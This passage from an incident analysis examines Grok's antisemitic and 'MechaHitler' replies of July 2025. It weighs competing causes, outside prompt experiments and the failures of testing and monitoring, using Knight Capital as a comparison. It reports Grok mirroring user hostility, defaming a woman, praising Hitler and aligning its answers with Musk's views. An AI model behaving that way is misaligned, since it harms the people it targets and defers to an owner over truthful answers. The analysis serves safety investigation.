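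The new published prompt restored the line about politically incorrect claims but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also quotes a warning that viewpoints from X users and the media are biased, which on its face would apply to a troll account such as Steinberg's. Another new line allowed Grok to ignore a user's format demands when a political question tried to force a partisan answer. Despite the apology, The Decoder doubted Grok's truth-seeking mission because Musk had presented it as a political counterweight to models such as ChatGPT and wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts". The Decoder also criticised xAI for disclosing little about its training data.

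When the bot returned, some users complained about the repair and asked for "MechaHitler" back. Grok told one of them that xAI had fixed a bug in old code that had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts". The bot could have taken this from the statement its account had just posted, so its reply does not confirm the explanation.

On 12 July, the date shown on the company's thread in Maginative's copy, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok away from both political extremes. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the general-purpose model underlying the chatbot. The company's statement, by contrast, had described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

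## July to September 2025: outside tests of xAI's explanation

Outsiders could not settle xAI's disagreement with Musk by repeating the company's ablations, because xAI did not publish the results and had deleted many of the replies. They could still check the company's explanation against the dates of the replies, the behaviour of other Grok products, and experiments on prompts.

### Five possible causes

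Besides the appended instructions, people blamed the published line about "politically incorrect" claims, the model's training, provocation by users, and direction from Musk. Each of these causes would have left different evidence.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Appended instructions | Hateful replies only from the public bot, and only in the 16 hours after 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July |
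| Published line | Hateful replies from about 6 July, wherever xAI used the line, and again after xAI restored it |
| Training | Hateful replies from every product built on the same model, whatever its prompt, until xAI changed the model |
| Provocation by users | Hateful replies only where users push for them, in any month when they try |
| Direction from Musk | Answers that move towards his opinions after he complains |

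These causes can work together. Musk can affect a reply only through a prompt, a training run or code, so his direction would have to act through one of the other causes. xAI's ablations could show that the hateful replies needed a particular line, but the replies may have needed something else as well.

### Antisemitic replies before the update

Grok's reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood came before the code update. According to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, Gizmodo was already reporting strange answers on Sunday, 6 July. *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?* (Amin, 2025), a story on an Indian news site, has the "Jewish Execs" reply in its headline. It was published at 8:26 AM on 7 July in India, which was 7:56 PM on 6 July in California, 27 hours before the update. MobileSyrup reproduces a Grok post of 7 July defending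 the bot's criticism of Hollywood as "well-documented".

Grok had apparently changed since June, when, according to eWeek, it wrote that various factors shape media content, "not just leaders' religion", and that claims of "Jewish control" were antisemitic. Two answers to differently worded questions are weak evidence of a change, but the July thread shows how little prompting Grok needed by then. The thread began with a viral post claiming that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". A user asked Grok, "once I know what?", and it brought up anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. Another user asked a leading question, whether "a particular group" was responsible, and Grok itself named Jewish executives.

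The published line may not explain this thread either. xAI added it to the public files on Sunday evening, after Gizmodo's report or shortly before it, although the line could have been in use earlier. The remaining candidate is the upgrade Musk announced on Friday, 4 July, whose contents xAI never described. In their letter to Musk, published by the U.S. Senate, members of Congress asked about testing before an update released on 4 July.

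Search results are another possible cause. Mowshowitz quotes a weekend exchange in which Grok said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It then said electing more Republicans was not inherently bad. Mowshowitz suspected the bot based its conclusions on whichever few sources it found, but he could not tell whether xAI had steered it to those sources or had let it rely on them too heavily.

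The weekend's replies were milder than Tuesday's. Grok attributed much of what it wrote about Hollywood to "critics" and "theories", and Mowshowitz thought a very generous reader could take this as an explanation of other people's claims. Nobody could read Tuesday's praise of Hitler that way. The code update could therefore explain why the replies suddenly got worse on Tuesday, but Grok had started repeating antisemitic ideas before the update.

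### Who started it

On 9 July, Musk explained that Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate. In its longer statement, as reproduced in *groks instructies*, xAI similarly said it had disabled the bot "due to increased abusive usage". Users were certainly abusing it by then.

The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had made such remarks unprompted. The Steinberg thread supports him. The user had asked only who the person in the screenshot was, and Grok, by Maginative's account, added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

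Johnston's objection seriously weakens the case for provocation as the main cause, but it does less to weaken xAI's explanation, which contains two mechanisms. First, the bot reinforced leanings that users had already brought out, which cannot explain a remark that nobody had invited. Second, the bot offered controversial opinions to be engaging, which does not require a hostile user. A model told to reply like a human on X, and not to fear giving offence, might well use a stock phrase of the antisemites who post there. However, a screenshot does not show the whole context, so a reply that looks unprompted may have been prompted.

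Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who had founded Twitter's applied sciences research team, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he also did not think provocation by users explained all the pro-Nazi replies, though he said developers cannot fully guard against users who trick a model into breaking its rules.

Provocation should also have produced similar results in other months. Migliarini and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over the replies in their collection from March to early October 2025. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09 per cent, and three people read every one. Most contained obscene language or casual insults, usually because users had asked Grok to play a character or had written in an aggressive tone that it copied. In one thread, a user swore at Grok and used a slur, and Grok correctly explained, in equally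 profane language, why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

So the bot sometimes mirrored hostility even without any known fault, which makes xAI's account of the July lines more believable. The same figures are almost useless for studying 8 July. The detector found no threats or attacks on identity, although the collection period includes the day when Grok praised Hitler. xAI had deleted many of those replies, and the researchers sampled only about half as many conversations per period in July as in most other months. They treat their toxicity rate as a lower bound.

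### Was the model part of the cause?

The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the trouble apparently stayed within the public bot. If training had made the model hateful in general, many users of the private Grok should have noticed.

But a private chat has no hostile thread to copy and no audience for a shocking answer, so even the same model would have had fewer chances to go wrong there. xAI also didn't disclose whether the two products ran on the same version of the model.

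On 12 July Musk blamed "garbage" in the foundation model for the difficulty of avoiding both "woke" answers and "mechahitler". He added that the next foundation model, V7, should be much better. On 13 July he complained that the internet held a vast mountain of left-wing nonsense, a smaller right-wing one, and "not much in the middle". His remark about "garbage" was therefore mostly a complaint about the political balance of the training text rather than a diagnosis of what happened on 8 July, although it seems to contradict xAI's explanation.

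xAI's sentence is also narrower than it first appears. The company wrote that the root cause was an update to a code path and that "this" was independent of the language model. Taken literally, it means that the company changed the code and not the model, which is compatible with Musk's complaint. The claim that the model's training made no difference to the replies would be much stronger, and ablations of the prompt could not establish it, because every test would use the same model.

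Before xAI mentioned the appended instructions, Messing and Mowshowitz both suspected that training was the cause. Messing said a model that has seen hateful text can imitate it, and that he would prevent this through further training or a separate hate-speech detector. He said that if one line in the prompt had been all that held Grok back, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was more likely to be the cause than the deleted line about political incorrectness.

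Mowshowitz was confident that adding that line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. His baseline assumption was fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). He also raised emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in others.

The appended instructions weaken this argument, because they provide the additional factor that Messing and Mowshowitz thought was missing, but they do not refute it. If ChatGPT or Claude would still behave well with the same eleven lines, then the difference lies in how xAI trained Grok.

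xAI called the instructions deprecated, which raises another doubt about its explanation. The bot had presumably used them before, though the company did not say when. If it had used them for weeks without praising Hitler, something else must have changed by July, such as the model, the rest of the prompt or the users' behaviour.

Little is public about what xAI changed in training. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the platform's released source code, lists Musk's request of 21 June for "divisive facts" to train Grok. Two weeks is a short time to collect such replies, train on them and release the result, and nobody outside xAI knows whether the company tried. The training guidelines were also mixed. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites internal documents, seen by Business Insider,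 that instructed the people who label training data to mark examples of "woke ideology" but also to avoid racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia.

A later comparison of models is mildly unfavourable to xAI. Swindle (2026) reports in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* that the Anti-Defamation League tested six chatbots for an index released in January 2026, and ranked Grok last and Claude first. Detecting antisemitism is a different skill from not producing it, and xAI had released newer models since July. Still, a model that is poor at recognising antisemitic content would be more likely to produce it when a thread leads that way.

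### The New York Times test

In early September 2025 The New York Times published the most systematic outside test of Grok's prompts, which The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets other software use the model directly, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This let them trace differences between the answers to the prompts.

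Grok's answer to the question about political violence changed as Musk had wanted. Under the prompt of 16 May, it would not choose between left and right "without neutral statistics", but under the prompt of 6 July it blamed the left. On 8 July Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but on 11 July it called this idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The shift was clearest on government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes the same split. An instruction to distrust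 the media evidently did not move all the answers in one political direction.

The reporters also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the public Grok's political slant came mainly from its prompts, and it counts against the idea that training had made the model a right-wing partisan.

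The test shows much less about the Hitler replies. The published prompts did not include the appended instructions, and the survey questions were not about Jews and reached the model without an angry thread or posts from X. The Decoder's summary nevertheless attributes the Hitler replies to the instruction to be "politically incorrect", as many people did before xAI published its explanation. The test neither supports nor refutes that attribution.

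xAI restored a version of the line within a week of removing it, and press reports from the following days do not describe a second wave of Hitler praise. This suggests that the line was not enough on its own to cause the first wave. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had by then reworded the line, removed the appended instructions and perhaps added a filter for hate speech.

### How far a short instruction can move a model

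Other models besides Grok also change their answers when someone adds a sentence to their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way for outsiders to detect such additions. They asked a model the same open questions under two system prompts, collected several answers to each, and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged each set and compared the two averages. To check whether the difference was more than chance, they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the sets and compared the averages again. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled pairs were as dissimilar as the real one, they concluded that the prompts differed.

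In one addition, they told a model that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. In others, they told it to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention it. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the method was correct on 95 to 100 per cent of the prompt pairs, including pairs with no change. They then wrote a version of Grok 4's published prompt with a conservative Christian slant, and the method was correct in all 50 trials.

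These results show that a short addition to a prompt reliably changes a model's answers, even to questions that do not mention the addition's subject. They do not show how large the change is or whether it is harmful. The method can detect the effect of even a spelling mistake in a prompt.

Two studies of toxic text come closer to the July case. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that more toxic input tended to produce more toxic output. Models further trained to follow instructions resisted this better than the same models without that training. Harmless input generally produced harmless output. These results fit the threads in which users goaded Grok, but not the Steinberg thread, where Grok answered a request to identify somebody with an insinuation about Jews.

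*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) examined the effect of prompting models to play characters. With the rest of the prompt and the group under discussion held fixed, dictators generally raised toxicity more than other characters did. The rise was pronounced in Qwen and DeepSeek, while Tencent's Hunyuan hardly changed. The same few words can therefore be dangerous in one model and almost harmless in another, so a company cannot blame the words alone.

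No outside team appears to have published a replication of the July behaviour itself. The July incident should be easier to test than the May one, because xAI published the appended instructions. A tester could give Grok its ordinary prompt, the prompt with the eleven lines, the prompt with the published line, and the prompt with both, and try each on hostile and harmless threads. If hateful replies appeared only when the eleven lines were present, with or without the published line, that would support xAI's explanation. If they appeared only with both additions, text that xAI had deliberately approved would be part of the cause. Running the same test on other companies' models would show how much depended on Grok's training. The main obstacle is that outsiders lack the model as it was on 8 July and the exact context the code assembled.

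### Musk's influence

There is strong evidence that Grok's politics were directed from the top. In another case besides the question about political violence, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported, in introducing a radio interview about the Times study, that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns.

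The published line also echoes Musk's request in June for "politically incorrect" but true statements. Whoever wrote it may have had that request in mind, whether or not Musk ordered the line.

Grok sometimes followed Musk without an explicit instruction. When people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said about the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that this happened especially on controversial subjects. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that as an xAI product it should align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

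None of this shows that Musk wanted antisemitic replies or knew about the appended instructions. In the Times results, a third of the answers had moved the other way, which also suggests limits to his control. His influence explains why xAI kept pushing Grok to be less "politically correct" and changed the prompt so often that week.

### Which causes fit together

The appended instructions remain the best explanation for Tuesday's outbreak. They would explain why it happened when it did and only in the public bot, and the experiments on toxic input make the mechanism plausible. xAI was also able to test the instructions directly, although outsiders cannot verify the result. Users then made the replies worse by provoking a bot that already tended to match their tone.

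The update cannot have caused the Hollywood replies, which came first. The bot had probably become more willing to repeat such claims because of something in the changes made between 4 and 6 July, which followed Musk's public demands, or in the sources it was reading. It is still unclear whether the published line contributed on Tuesday. The line was live when the old instructions came back, and both encouraged the bot to disregard political correctness, so they may have reinforced each other.

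Training is the hardest cause to assess. The private Grok behaved normally and the business version gave neutral answers, so xAI is unlikely to have trained a generally hateful model. But Grok's training still determined how readily three lines about tone, engagement and political correctness could lead it to answer a question about a screenshot with praise of Hitler.

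## The July update as a failure of testing and monitoring

The appended instructions are the best explanation for the replies of 8 July 2025, but they do not explain why old text could reach the public bot or why it stayed there for 16 hours. A CAST analysis can start from xAI's account of the code update and look for the controls that should have prevented both failures.

The losses were worse than in May, when readers got a misleading digression. In July the bot falsely accused a woman in an old video of celebrating the deaths of children, wrote violent stories about a named man, and praised Hitler in public threads. The hazard was a live bot whose complete instructions led it to match whatever hostility it found in a thread. The hazard began when the update took effect at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and ended when xAI disabled the bot. Someone who asked the bot for a recipe or a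 cricket score that night would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

### A change outside the prompt file

In May xAI had promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review. According to xAI, nobody modified the prompt in July, but an update to code that runs before the language model added old instructions to the model's input.

xAI has not published that code, but an invented program shows how easily this can happen. The program can build the bot's context in two ways. The current way loads the approved prompt file. An older way also adds a block of eleven instructions, and the program uses it only when a setting named "legacy" is on. Nobody has switched it on for months. Then an engineer tidies the code that reads settings, and afterwards the program treats a missing setting as "on" instead of "off". The next reply gets the approved prompt and the eleven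 old instructions together.

A prompt reviewer would have nothing to check, because the prompt file has not changed. A code reviewer normally sees only the changed lines, which concern settings. The eleven instructions are elsewhere in the program and have not changed, so the reviewer would not normally see them. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have to remember that they exist and work out that the new line switches them on.

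Making such an update is as ordinary as clearing an aircraft for take-off, and both are dangerous when the situation differs from what everyone believes. An earlier unsafe control action made the fault possible. Somebody had retired the old instructions but left them where the program could still access them. Keeping old text can be useful in case the new text goes wrong, but then somebody has to keep track of it.

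Leveson calls it "asynchronous evolution" when one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. The Ariane 5 rocket followed a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but reused its inertial reference software, which relied on an assumption that no longer held, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. At xAI, the approved prompt had been revised several times while the old instructions stayed in the code.

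Responsibility also tends to be unclear where two departments meet. Leveson cites an iron and steel plant in which a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal stopped working, each department waited for the other to repair it. A similar gap can open between the people who write a bot's prompt and the people who write the code around it. The writers look after the wording, the programmers look after the software, and nobody reads the finished text that the model receives. It is not publicly known whether xAI divides the work this way.

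### What people believed the bot was reading

Anyone at xAI who checked the approved prompt on the morning of 8 July would have found the new line about "politically incorrect" claims but none of the eleven old instructions. Their process model would have been wrong and would have led them to the wrong repair.

There are signs that this happened. On Tuesday evening xAI deleted the published line, and in its first statement that day it talked about improving the model's training. Neither measure would have removed the appended instructions. But the deletion may have been only a precaution, and xAI may have known more than it put in a hurried statement.

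The public made the same mistake, more understandably, because xAI had invited people to treat the published files as the bot's instructions. Before May, outsiders knew that they could not see the prompt, but in July they had a file that looked complete. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* traced the replies to two lines in the published prompt, one about politically incorrect claims and one about media bias. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz blamed a published passage while calling it "pretty innocuous".

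Willison noticed that the line xAI blamed had never been in those files, and he called the manual process of publishing them "clearly not adequate for the job". The same day he came across another case that shows how little outsiders can learn by asking a model. Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok at the time, appeared to refuse to reveal its system prompt. Willison then added that the page might have failed to display text inside certain tags. In one screenshot Heavy seemed to reveal its prompt, but the text might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which it could have found by searching. He could not tell which was true.

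The prompt file is only one of several routes into the model's context, so a control on that file leaves the others open. The safety constraint therefore has to apply to the assembled context, where the routes join. xAI should not release any change to a prompt, code, a setting or the model until somebody has checked the complete context that results. For the Milstar satellite, the equivalent would have been to test the software with the constants it would use in flight.

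Much of this check can be automated. Before a release, software could run the new code on a few hundred stored posts and save the complete text sent to the model. Apart from the parts that should vary, such as the user's question, the thread and the search results, that text should match the approved prompt exactly. If the approved prompt contained ten instructions, as the May template did, the July update would have produced contexts with twenty-one, and the release could have waited until somebody explained the other eleven.

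The stored posts might not trigger the fault, for example if the old code ran only for replies in one language. So the live program should make the same comparison just before it calls the model, and post nothing if it finds fixed text that nobody has approved. The check takes almost no computation, because it only compares two pieces of text.

The comparison does not show whether the approved text is good, and it does not work for an analysis that another model writes anew for each post. To check either one, xAI would have to look at the bot's behaviour.

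### Checks before the public sees a reply

The tests xAI describes start with a new language model, so an update to the surrounding code may not have triggered them. Staff may also have expected little harm from a few lines of instructions. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, reports a common view that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality. An engineer who held that view would see little reason to run a long set of tests after a routine update.

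If xAI had tested the July update from end to end, the result would have depended on which threads the testers chose. If the eleven lines produced a hateful reply to one ordinary question in a thousand, a test with 60 ordinary questions would have missed the fault 94 per cent of the time, since 0.999^60 is about 0.94. If the same lines produced a hateful reply in one hostile thread out of five, a test with 20 hostile threads would have missed it only about 1 per cent of the time. These rates are invented, but xAI's explanation that the bot was copying the tone of the people around it implies a difference of this kind, so 20 well-chosen threads would have been a far better test than hundreds of random ones.

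The tests would also have to build the context with the live bot's own code. A test program that loads the approved prompt and sends it straight to the model would pass no matter what the update had changed. The Milstar teams had the same problem when they ran their simulations with default values.

After the shutdown, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. To run similar simulations before the update, it would have had to invent threads, which it could have based on the many real ones on X. Testing single replies would not have been enough, because the worst replies came after users had pressed the bot to go further. Another language model could have played the provoking user for five or six turns, reading each answer and making the next question a little more provocative.

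People on X will still find approaches that testers did not think of. The context also changes after release. Within days of the incident, Grok 4's searches picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, which a simulation from the week before could not have contained.

Releasing the update to a small share of replies first would have limited the damage but might not have revealed the fault. At the 1,400 replies an hour assumed for May, the bot would post about 22,000 replies in 16 hours. If one reply in a thousand were hateful, a full release would produce about 22 hateful replies in that time. A release to one per cent of replies would have only a one-in-five chance of producing any, so staff might conclude that the update was safe and extend it to all replies.

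xAI would also have to assign whole threads to the new version. If it assigned single replies at random, the old version would sometimes answer in a thread that already contained a hostile post from the new one, and staff could no longer compare the two.

A shadow release, in which the bot's drafts stay private, would have done no public damage. Anyone reading the drafts would probably have caught the bot's first remark about the surname "Steinberg". The drafts could not have shown the escalation, because users could not have replied to them.

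The last chance to check a reply is after Grok has written it and before it is published. On 8 July xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted on X, so the company evidently thought such a filter was feasible. Filters have trouble with a bot that people use for fact-checking, because many legitimate answers mention Hitler or quote a slur. They also miss insinuations such as "Every damn time", which contains no offensive word.

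Migliarini and colleagues' toxicity detector flagged 0.09 per cent of the replies in their collection, which would be one or two an hour at 1,400 replies an hour. At that rate, a program that switched the bot off after ten flagged replies in an hour would almost never do so by chance. If a bad update raised the share to 1 per cent, the program would probably stop the bot within an hour or two, at any time of night. A fault that added only one or two flagged replies an hour would stay under the limit. Users could also learn to trigger the shutdown on purpose by goading the bot, so somebody would have to be able to turn it back on quickly.

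### Sixteen hours of feedback

Once the update was live, xAI had to rely on monitoring, which is a feedback loop with delays. Bad replies have to appear, someone has to notice them, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect.

xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM Pacific time on 8 July and dated its first observation of bad replies only to "the morning". If staff noticed them just before noon, the fault went unnoticed for 13 hours and the bot stayed on for another 3 hours and 13 minutes. If they noticed them at 6 AM, detection took 7 hours and the shutdown another 9 hours and 13 minutes. The faster the company was at noticing, the slower it was at acting. Even the shortest possible gap between detection and shutdown would have allowed about 4,500 more replies at the assumed rate, though most of them were probably harmless.

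Leveson calls it a basic principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Grok's measuring channel was staff and X users who complained. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw an advantage in this and called Grok in some ways "the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet". Anyone could search its posts, but the public could object to them only after seeing them, and in July some users were goading the bot into saying worse.

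Reading replies by hand is also a poor way to judge an outbreak. Mowshowitz quotes Anna Salamon, who spent ten minutes scanning the bot's replies and found some she disliked, but nothing as bad as the headlines described. xAI may have deleted the worst by then. But an employee who took a similar sample early on Tuesday could have been equally reassured, since most threads on X are not hostile and the bot would have answered them normally.

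The operators at Shell's Moerdijk plant had a related difficulty. Leveson notes that they saw temperatures but not the rate of increase, which is hard for people to work out. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. For the bot, the useful measurement would have been the share of replies that a detector flagged, compared with the same hour a week earlier.

Noticing something odd does not guarantee a response either. A week before the Milstar launch, an engineer at the launch site saw roll-rate readings much lower than she expected. The on-site specialists could not explain them and had her colleagues call the designers in Denver. She left a voice message there and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. When the supervisor and the lead designer finally spoke, they agreed that the new flight data would change the readings, and neither asked to see the figures. On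 launch day another engineer ran a check that came out normal because it used default constants. People were unsure how to report the anomaly because it was a "concern" and not a "deviation".

Early reports about Grok could have been similarly explained away. xAI had loosened the bot's published instructions on Sunday, so an offensive reply on Tuesday morning might have looked like a result of that change or of a user's provocation. Nobody outside the company knows whether staff reasoned this way.

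### Who could stop the bot, and when

xAI wrote that it "immediately began investigating" when it saw the bad replies. An investigation does not need a live bot, though. Engineers can copy the offending threads and repeat them on a private version, which is roughly what the company's ablations must have done. Stopping the bot and finding the fault are separate decisions, and the bot was easy to stop. An aircraft cannot simply switch off in mid-flight, but a silent chatbot endangers nobody, and the main costs are some annoyed users and some embarrassment.

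xAI attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", which suggests that it was responding to the growing number of people exploiting the fault rather than to the first reply that praised Hitler. The company has not published a threshold for shutting the bot down, and it may not have had one. Without a threshold, the person on duty has to decide how many terrible replies justify a shutdown, knowing that the company's owner has just promoted the bot as improved.

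Leveson writes that organisations commonly deal with delays in a control loop by giving responsibility to lower levels, which get their information sooner. For the bot, this would mean letting the person who reads the replies switch it off without asking anyone. A written rule would help, such as "if two replies in an hour praise a mass murderer, turn the bot off and then call the engineers". Management would have to accept in advance that the rule will sometimes stop the bot for a bad reason. It should also be clear which staff control the switch, because the bot involves both a language model and a social network. xAI owned both by then, but an employee on the night shift might still not know whom to call.

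On 15 May, less than eight weeks before the update, xAI had promised extra checks on prompt edits, published prompts and a team to watch the bot round the clock. The extra checks did not apply to a change to code, and the published prompts misled people about the cause. The monitoring team was the relevant measure, because the update went live at 11 PM. xAI's July account mentions user feedback and monitoring by technical staff, but not this team. If the team was on duty, it either missed the first replies, saw few of them because most American users were asleep, or could not stop the bot. If the team did not exist yet, xAI had released a change late at night without it.

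Leveson writes that when the same or similar causes recur, an organisation should also analyse why it did not fix the problem the first time. If a pressure relief valve is badly designed, for example, a company can replace that valve, replace all valves of the same design, or review how it uses relief valves everywhere, but lasting improvement requires correcting the process that produced the bad design. By comparison, xAI's main preventive measure in May was narrow. It strengthened the review of prompt edits, the step that had let the May edit through. A broader response would have covered every route by which instructions reach the model.

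### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after reviving software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the failure in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

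Knight's order router split each customer's order into many smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when the order was filled. Knight retired the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When orders with the flag began to arrive on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer count the shares already traded, so it kept sending out orders. The router made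 over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Before the July incident, xAI, like Knight, had left something obsolete where a running program could reach it, and both companies had put their controls in the wrong place. Knight's other systems could catch erroneous orders before they reached the router, but the company had no adequate check on what the router sent to the market. xAI reviewed the prompt file but, as far as outsiders know, not the finished context.

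Knight also had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Installing the software in stages did not help either, because the orders that triggered the fault only came on the last day. Releasing a Grok update to a small share of replies would miss a fault in the same way if none of those replies were in a hostile thread.

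When trading went wrong, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that the firm needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In Grok's case, restoring an earlier prompt file, the obvious repair after a bad prompt edit, would have left the eleven old instructions in place, though it would not have made Grok worse.

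Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand", and the same criticism fits xAI's stricter review of prompt edits after May.

Knight's failure would have been easier to detect automatically than Grok's. A simple program could have compared the number of orders leaving Knight's router with the number entering it and stopped the router when they diverged. There is no comparable numerical check for a chatbot's replies. Power Peg was also plainly defective by 2012, whereas Grok's old instructions were understandable English that the bot had presumably followed before. Knight bore most of the losses from its own mistake, while much of the harm from Grok's replies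 fell on people who had no connection with xAI.

A specific rule also required brokers to control such risks, and the SEC could make Knight hire an independent consultant to examine its software and its response to incidents. Nobody at Knight had wanted the router to trade without limit, whereas Musk had publicly asked for a bolder Grok.

### When leaders want bolder replies

In STAMP, a company's leaders are controllers too. Their commands are goals, budgets and priorities, which people lower down turn into prompts and code. In June Musk set a goal of this kind when he publicly demanded a less cautious Grok, and the prompt line that xAI published two days before the outbreak resembled his demands.

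CAST does not treat an owner's wish for a chatbot that annoys people as an error, and some users want one too. Leveson allows an organisation to be flexible in how it reaches its safety goals, but not in whether it keeps to them. She also writes that leaders who delegate decisions must state explicitly the values that should guide them. The published line, as Techdirt quotes it, allowed politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". That limit concerns only evidence, and a bot that reads posts on X can find apparent evidence for almost anything. A clearer limit, which staff could write tests for, would be that the bot may report an unpopular finding about crime but must never draw conclusions about a person from a surname.

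When the limit is vague, staff have to guess how far the leaders want to go, and the safest guess may be to go a little further than the last version. Leveson writes that managers at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed workers, put short-term profit ahead of process safety, and that the culture discouraged workers from reporting problems upwards. No public evidence shows that anybody at xAI raised a warning about the July changes or suppressed one, so an investigator would have to ask.

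Some people thought the outcome was close to what Musk wanted. Mowshowitz quotes James Medlock, who called the replies a success at alignment (making an AI do what its maker intends) "given Elon's posts". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, answered that Musk neither intended nor benefited from a bot calling itself MechaHitler, and Mowshowitz agreed. The shutdown supports Yudkowsky's view, since a company that wanted such replies would not have switched off the bot and apologised. But a leader can cause harm without wanting it, by asking for behaviour that is close to harmful and leaving too little time or authority for checks.

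"Change-management failure" therefore accurately describes part of the loss. It explains how retired text got into the live context, why nobody caught it before release, and why one update affected every reply. The same update could have happened at a company with an uncontroversial owner, where the retired text might have covered something harmless, such as emoji use.

Poor change control does not explain why the old text said what it did. Somebody at xAI had written, and presumably approved, an instruction not to be afraid to offend the politically correct. A reviewer who saw it in the assembled context on 7 July would have found a similar line in the current prompt, and might well have let it through. Even a perfect procedure for managing changes only ensures that the live bot matches what the company has approved, including any policy that is itself close to hazardous.

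xAI's own label for the cause was narrower still. It called the code update the "root cause". Leveson observes that investigators tend to find root causes low in an organisation, where a repair is cheap and does not implicate management. Deleting the old code was necessary, but it left open who decides how bold the bot may be. She also thinks that people who will suffer the losses should have a say when managers decide to live with a risk. The woman in the video had none.

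### What an investigator would still need

An official investigation could ask xAI for the following facts, none of which is public.

| Missing fact | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The code update and the record of its review | Whether a reviewer could have seen that it brought back old text |
| The tests that xAI ran on the update, if any | Whether the tests missed the fault or never took place |
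| When xAI retired the old instructions, and how the bot behaved under them | Whether the words were dangerous alone or only together with something newer |
| The complete context behind one of the hateful replies | What the model was reading, including posts and search results |
| The results of the ablations | How much each line contributed, and whether the published line did |
| The time and source of the first alarm | How long detection took, and whether staff, software or a user raised it |
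| Who decided to disable the bot, and on what grounds | Whether the people who saw the replies had the authority to act |
| What leaders asked for before the changes of 4–6 July, and any objections | Whether pressure from above weakened the checks |

The SEC established most of the equivalent facts about Knight, including the time, to the minute, of the first unread email. xAI disclosed little even of what AI companies ordinarily make public. It had scheduled the release of Grok 4 for the day after the shutdown, and Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it had published no safety report for the model. Leading laboratories usually publish one with a major release. xAI claimed to have carried out internal evaluations but gave no details.

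## August 2025 to December 2026: whether the new controls held

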